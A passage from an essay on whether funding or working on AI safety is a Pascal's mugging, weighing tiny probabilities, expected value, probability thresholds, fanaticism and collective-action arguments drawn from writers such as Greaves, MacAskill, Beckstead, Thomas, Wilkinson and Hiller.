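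The size of the future matters a great deal at these odds. If $10,000 buys a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone, it saves an average of 0.8 of a life among the 8 billion people now alive. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the same $10,000 would save 2.5 lives if spent on bednets that protect people from malaria, so bednets are the better buy if only people now alive are counted.

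If the baseline risk is 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent, and $1 billion still prevents 1 percent of the catastrophes, the gift has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe and saves an expected 80 of the people now alive. The donor's chance of making a difference is still tiny, but a high baseline can justify the gift without counting people who don't exist yet.

Even at lower odds, the argument may not need septillions of future people. Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that people who ignore very small probabilities can still care most about the far future. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of the paper, she calculates that humanity would have to last only another 265 years for AI safety to beat the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. She assumes that the population reaches 11 billion and stays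 there.

### Efforts that may backfire

These estimates leave out the chance of doing harm, which Karnofsky had raised against the Singularity Institute. One of Thornley's readers objected that the stranger in the alley either fixes the coin or does nothing, whereas AI safety work can also cause the catastrophe. The reader added that most people in the field think some respected projects are making things worse, though they disagree about which. Thornley agreed that people should count this risk.

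Greaves and MacAskill think it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that work on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems reasonable for the field as a whole, since people who try to prevent something usually make it less likely. It is less reassuring for someone choosing between particular projects, because some could be harmful even if the average project helps.

### Voting and the marginal dollar

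Wiblin's comparison with elections is the most common reply to the charge. He had never heard anyone say that people should refuse to campaign just because the chance of success is low and the payoff is high. Lewis makes the same point about voting. In an election with n voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is very roughly between 1/n and 10/n, depending on how close the race is. In a large country, that chance is well below one in a million.

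Voting can still be worthwhile for someone who cares about other people. If a voter has a 1 in 20 million chance of deciding the election, and the better government is worth $100 to each of 200 million residents, the vote does an expected $1,000 of good. In a country twice the size, the chance would be about half as large and twice as many people would benefit, so the expected good would be about the same. Chappell concludes that the size of the probability doesn't matter by itself, provided the number of people affected grows to match.

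Critics have two answers. The first is that voting has benefits even when the result isn't close. Each voter helps sustain the habit of voting, on which democracy depends, and the margin of victory can affect what the winner does. Similarly, a researcher who doesn't avert a catastrophe may still have done something useful, such as making an AI system more reliable, but nobody would choose the career for that reason alone.

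The other answer is that a career is a much larger sacrifice than an hour at the polls. A 40-year career takes about 80,000 hours, so at the same stakes it would need a 1 in 250 chance of success to do as much good per hour as the vote in the example. The stakes are higher for extinction, though. The election was worth $20 billion, while eight billion lives are worth $32 trillion even if each counts for only $4,000, roughly what it costs to save one with bednets. That is 1,600 times as much, so the career would need only about a 1 in 400,000 chance. Wiblin's figure of 1 in 17,000 is well above that, but the version with a hundredfold larger field and his original 10 percent is below it.

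This comparison won't satisfy someone who wants to be *likely* to achieve something. One Effective Altruism Forum participant would like their career to have a decent probability of making things much better, and suggested that a person might reasonably ignore quite large probabilities when planning a whole life. They thought that someone unsure about this could put some of their effort into long shots, but not most of it.

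Yudkowsky replies more generally that when a large effort can only succeed or fail, each added unit of work or money will "rightly, justly, and unavoidably" have a small effect on the probability of success. If a $10 billion programme has a 10 percent chance of preventing extinction, the average dollar buys a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing it. Anyone who refuses to spend a dollar at those odds must also refuse to fund the programme.

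Donors to ordinary charities can also have only a small chance of making a difference. One donor to the Against Malaria Foundation said their $3,000 had only a low probability of causing a distribution of nets that would not otherwise have happened, and that this didn't worry them. The foundation buys nets in bulk, so most gifts don't change the number of distributions, while a few have a large effect. But the donor can check that nets are distributed and that fewer children die where they are, whereas someone who gives to AI safety has no comparable way to check that the whole programme works.

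### How small is too small?

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714 that people must treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived this idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who maximise expected utility will sometimes give up nearly everything for a long shot, and will then very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death. He concludes that people should set a probability threshold and ignore any possibility below it, whatever is at stake.

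Writers disagree about how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. In the eighteenth century, the French writers Buffon and Condorcet set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 144,768, respectively. The mathematician Émile Borel later suggested about one in a million. Monton sets his own at 5 × 10^-16, or one in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's, but he thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

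| | Chance of success | Buffon | Condorcet | Borel | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin's team of five | 1 in 3,300 | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| One member of the team | 1 in 17,000 | ignore | counts | counts | counts |
| $1 billion for AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | ignore | counts | counts | counts |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | ignore | ignore | ignore | counts |
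| Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | ignore | ignore | ignore | ignore |

Everyday precautions suggest that Buffon's threshold is too high. Greaves and MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries a one in a million risk of death, and that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. The $1 billion in their example has a chance of making a difference that is ten times as large. They find it harder to think of a sensible everyday choice that depends on a one in 10 billion chance. Their closest example is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which cuts the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they suspect that people have other reasons for doing it.

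They think one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail is that the probabilities may be too small for individuals, though not for society. They tentatively keep using expected value because they trust their intuitions about society more than their intuitions about very low probabilities.

Another problem with thresholds is that the result depends on how the effort is divided. If Wiblin's researcher works 10,000 days, each day has roughly a 1 in 170 million chance of averting the catastrophe. Borel's threshold would then justify the career but not any single day of it. Buffon's would justify the work of the team of five but not that of any one member. Wiblin objected in 2012 that a threshold might rule out a project for one person but allow it for a hundred people.

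An outcome can also be divided into many improbable versions. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, so a person who ignored every improbable outcome would ignore the whole offer. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. Someone who did this would value the ten years properly and still refuse the mugger, but would again face the problem of deciding where the extremes begin.

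Even when a project is judged as a whole, its chance of making a difference can fall below Borel's threshold. By 2012, NASA had spent $71 million on a survey to find large asteroids near Earth. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that it reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10^-16 for every $100, or about 1 in 3 billion for the entire survey. Borel would have to ignore that reduction. Someone with his threshold could still support the survey because it also protects people from collisions that wouldn't cause extinction. But probably few of its supporters think the reduction in extinction risk counts for nothing.

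Chappell would keep the asteroid survey because its probabilities are well supported. In a reply to Lewis, he proposes that a small probability is Pascalian only if it is both ridiculously tiny and poorly grounded in evidence. Astronomers have counted asteroids and can calculate their orbits, whereas the figures for AI safety could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Lewis agrees that the quality of the evidence matters but prefers to account for it by lowering the estimate. On that approach, someone who finds the subject outlandish might divide their estimate by a hundred and should then act on the lower figure.

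Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives another reason to ignore some tiny probabilities, which is that the evidence is often too coarse to tell them apart from zero. A bathroom scale can't weigh a sheet of paper. This seems a good reason to ignore the mugger, but it is less persuasive for a donor, who may be able to estimate a small effect from a larger one. A person can weigh a packet of 500 sheets and divide by 500. In the same way, if there is decent evidence about what $1 billion would do, someone giving $10,000 can estimate their share of the effect without direct evidence about a donation that small.

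### Why decision theorists disagree

Every answer to the mugger has an unattractive consequence, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a story. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9 percent. This is a very good trade, so the person accepts. The devil keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and the person accepts those for the same reason. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

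There are only three ways to respond:

- Accept every trade, and give up a sure thing for practically no chance of a vast reward. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Refuse at some point, and turn down an unlimited improvement to avoid a minute increase in risk. They call this timidity.
- Say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last isn't better than the first. "Better than" then stops working the way people normally assume it does.

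A discounting threshold is a form of timidity. The ticket's probability falls to 1 in 17,000 after about 9,700 trades and to 1 in 10 billion after about 23,000, and neither trade is an obvious place to stop.

Timidity also has stranger results. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. It is then changed so that a win saves 10,000 lives in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 in the remaining case, which is clearly an improvement. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the number of lives usually saved by ten and saving one fewer in the unlucky case, a win saves 10^1,003 lives in 99 cases out of 100 and nobody in the remaining case. A timid person may have to say that the original raffle was at least as good, because the chance of saving anybody has dropped from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

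A timid theory can also make the value of helping people depend on events in distant galaxies. For example, if there is a maximum amount of good that the universe can contain, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would be almost worthless once enough good things had happened elsewhere.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* concludes that accepting fanaticism is better than living with such results. Its main example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for speculative physics research. The research might allow blissful minds to exist forever, but the chance that the donation brings this about could be as low as 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should save the person with malaria, but doesn't trust it, because people often misjudge small chances. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict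 on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

These findings show that people handle small probabilities badly, but not which way to correct the mistake in Wilkinson's example. Ignoring a 1 percent risk of harm is a much more ordinary error than declining to bet a life on a 1 in 10^100 chance. Accepting fanaticism also has a problem of its own. It leads back to Pascal's original wager because, as Beckstead and Thomas argue, reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite reward above every finite good.

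Most arguments for AI safety don't depend on fanaticism, because they don't require every chance to be worth taking, however small. A person can refuse the devil's 30,000th trade and still take a job with a 1 in 17,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The donor with $10,000 has more reason to worry about which theory is right.

### Muggers who cancel out

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) try to show that Pascal can follow expected value and still keep his wallet. In their dialogue, a second stranger points out that someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing the mugger. This is no less likely than the mugger keeping his promise, and Pascal overlooked it only because nobody had mentioned it. The two possibilities cancel, so Pascal has only his 10 livres left to consider.

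The reply resembles the many-gods objection, which Yudkowsky doubted would work for finite rewards. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to think either possibility more likely. If anything, the mugger's offer makes him less believable, since a being who could grant quadrillions of happy days would have little need for a wallet.

Hiller and Hasan don't recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. Their Pascal thinks a car trip has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and a smaller chance of making it better, so he counts the difference. By the same standard, the chance that AI safety research prevents a catastrophe cancels only if the research is equally likely to cause one, or if a catastrophe is equally likely to be averted because somebody didn't do the research. A critic could argue that the research is equally likely to cause a catastrophe,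 but would need reasons based on the research itself rather than on how small the probability is.

The stranger's claim in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is harder to cancel out. He says that a secret group is about to release a plague, and that the local brewery also makes vaccines but is £2 short on the vaccine plant's electricity bill, which buying one more pint would cover. Balfour's Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the rest of the story a one in a million chance, so the chance that it is all true is one in a quadrillion. With 10 quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

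Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 percent chance of dying out early from some other cause. That still leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days, for the price of a pint. (The stranger says 200 days, but has just put the average life at 20,000.) Monton's threshold wouldn't have protected Pascal either, since one in a quadrillion is twice that threshold.

The stranger then warns Pascal that every choice he makes from now on will be a mugging. If he drives to one shop, he might collide with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has orange packaging, which might put a future leader in an aggressive mood. The stranger praises the story but insists that the two risks won't be *exactly* equal, and that even the smallest difference determines which shop an expected value maximiser chooses.

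Hiller and Hasan reply in a footnote that their solution works against Balfour only where the risks are symmetrical, and that they think at least some are. The two shops seem to be such a case, because Pascal can invent a disaster for either and has no evidence that favors one. It is much harder to see the same symmetry between funding research into a danger and not funding it.

### Judging donations singly or together

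On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, £2 given to AI safety is only about 25 times as likely to avert a catastrophe as the pint in the stranger's offer. If a chance of one in a quadrillion is too small to act on, it is hard to believe that 25 in a quadrillion is large enough.

When more people give money to AI safety, their small chances of averting a catastrophe add up, so a billion dollars has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting one. But giving the stranger a billion pints is no more likely to work than giving him one, because the outcome depends only on whether he is telling the truth. Likewise with God's coin, if a million people give their wallets to the stranger in the alley, the chance that he can fix the toss is still one in a quadrillion.

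One of Thornley's readers changed that story so that the payments do add up. Suppose, for example, that exactly one of a billion wallets contains the part needed to fix God's coin, so each wallet has a one in a billion chance of being the right one. Heaven is certain if everyone hands theirs over, but everyone faces an even chance of hell if they all follow a rule of keeping their wallets.

Kosonen uses a similar case against people who say that an individual's chance of preventing extinction is small enough to ignore. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and humanity has a million cheap rockets, each with an independent one in a million chance of deflecting it. Firing all of them gives humanity about a 63 percent chance of surviving, but someone who applies Condorcet's threshold to each rocket would fire none.

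A donor can object that they control only one rocket. It has a one in a million chance of making the difference if nobody else fires, and less if everyone else does, because it matters only when the others miss. On this view, the 63 percent applies to a collective choice that no individual gets to make, and someone who judges an act only by the good that act does should ignore it. To give that figure any weight, the donor needs another principle, such as doing their part in a worthwhile group effort.

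Governments and large foundations don't face this problem, because they decide about many rockets at once. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested using humanity's resources to judge when a chance is too small to act on. Spending $70 billion over 20 years would pay for ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant had an independent 1 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction, at least one would probably succeed. If each had a one in a billion chance, the chance that any would succeed is about 1 percent, which the commenter still thought worth the money. At one in a trillion each, it falls to 1 in 100,000, and the commenter was much more sceptical. The commenter admitted that the choice of scale was fairly arbitrary, but this approach explains why a person might accept a one in a billion chance from a grant and refuse the same chance from a mugger.

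Different projects' chances of success add up only if the projects don't all depend on the same unlikely assumption. If every current approach to AI safety required the same idea, and that idea had a one in a million chance of being right, the chance that any of them succeeds would be one in a million or less, even with a thousand times as many researchers. A critic who wants to call the whole effort a Pascal's mugging, and not just one person's share of it, has to argue that all the approaches depend on a similarly unlikely assumption.
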